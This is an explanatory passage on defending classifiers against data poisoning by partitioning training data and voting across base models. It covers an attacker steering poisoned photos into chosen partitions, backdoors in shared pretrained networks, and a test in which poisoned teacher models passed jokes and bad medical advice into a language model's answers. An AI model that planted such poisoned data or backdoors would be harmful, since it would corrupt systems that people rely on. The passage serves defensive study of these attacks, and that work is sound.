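Suppose Dana joins the company, and every model trained on a photo of her recognises her while the rest vote "stranger". She needs photos in at least 26 of the 50 partitions to win the vote. Because each photo is assigned to a partition at random, this takes about 37 photos on average. A certificate against nine changes requires 34 models to recognise her, which takes about 57 photos.

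An attacker such as Carl may need fewer photos than Dana. If the hash is the sum of the pixel values, he can adjust 26 photos so that each goes to a different partition. Wang and Feizi suggest multiplying the pixel values by random weights before adding them up, which makes this harder. Carl would then need about as many photos as Dana.

The delay is more dangerous when the new information is about an attack. If a spam filter requires many reports before it blocks a new kind of fraudulent message, it doesn't protect the first people who report the message or others who receive it that day. But the filter can't act on just the first few reports, because a contractor could send false ones to get a rival's bid blocked.

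Counting support by date makes the delay explicit. Wang and Feizi's earlier method, Temporal Aggregation, trains each base model on data from a different period. It certifies predictions against attacks that began recently or were brief. If 12 monthly models all agree, information that first appeared in the last five months can't change the answer, even if it is true.

The classifier learns new information sooner when it doesn't contradict older training data. If the existing models' votes on an input are scattered across many classes, a few models that predict the right class may be enough to decide the result. The delay is longest when the facts change, for example when a road sign gets a new meaning and thousands of old photos are still labelled with the previous one.

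### Features from trusted data

The most effective way to reduce these drawbacks is to learn as little as possible from data that an attacker could have poisoned. If a network has already learned to describe faces from trusted photos, a base model may need only one photo of Ana to recognise her. This is why Levine and Feizi's base models needed so few labels when an attacker could change only the labels.

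Even so, a base model with no photo of Ana can't name her. The defender can let such models abstain, as Wang and colleagues did in one test. Ana then wins 23 to 0 instead of losing to "stranger". But if all 50 models abstain on Carl's face, one planted photo is enough to win 1 to 0, so the system must also require a minimum number of votes.

All this assumes that the pretraining data are clean. A backdoor in a shared pretrained network would reach every base model, and the certificate would not cover it. Ghitu and Wicker make this assumption when they certify only the fine-tuning data. Peri and colleagues also applied their neighbour filter to features from a network they had first trained on clean images. But most large pretrained networks were trained on web data that nobody has fully checked.

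The trusted data must also be separate from the data the defender wants to protect. Feldman and Zhang tried to measure memorisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, by training one network on all the images and then retraining only its last layer on random samples. This method completely failed to detect the memorised images, because single images mostly influenced the earlier layers. A vote among last layers would also miss such influence if the features they share were learned from poisoned data.

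Using features learned from trusted data may not make accuracy more equal across groups. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on faces, differentially private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, even though the network was pretrained on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues found that adding altered copies of the training images also helps, because the models learn more from each example. This assumes the alterations don't change the correct label. Each copy must also stay in the same partition as its original, since otherwise one poisoned photo could influence several models. Rotating Ana's 30 photos to make 300 would therefore still leave 27 models without any of her photos.

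### Lower thresholds and human checks

A company could require less support where mistakes matter less, for example at the canteen door rather than the server room door. This assumes that an attacker can't turn a small mistake into a large one. If the canteen door also leads to the offices, it needs the same threshold as the front door.

Narang and colleagues tested a lower threshold with four teachers, only three of which taught the model to end with a joke. Requiring all four to agree removed the joke from all 128 answers, while requiring three kept it in 104. The lower threshold also let through more harmful answers. The number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one teacher trained on bad medical advice to 13 with two and 36 with three. Two harmful teachers should have been too few to meet the threshold, but the rule compares single tokens and doesn't check whether the whole answer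 is harmful.

The defender could also lower the threshold for people with few photos. Feldman's related suggestion is to limit memorisation less strictly in groups that lose more accuracy. A lower threshold would help Ana get in, but it would also make her easier to impersonate than colleagues with hundreds of photos.

A system can avoid this choice by sending weakly supported answers to a person for review. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant that prepares a bank transfer and highlights any detail with a weak certificate so that the user can check it. To do so, the user needs a reliable record of the right amount and account.

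Review also burdens some employees more than others. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have too few photos and each enters the building four times a day, the receptionist has to make 200 checks a day, all on the same 50 people. The company can reduce this burden by taking new photos during the checks. If the receptionist has compared the person with their passport and the photo goes straight into a protected store, the company can safely copy it into all 50 partitions. Dana would then need only one photo instead of 37, provided that nobody has bribed the receptionist and Dana isn't wearing a trigger.
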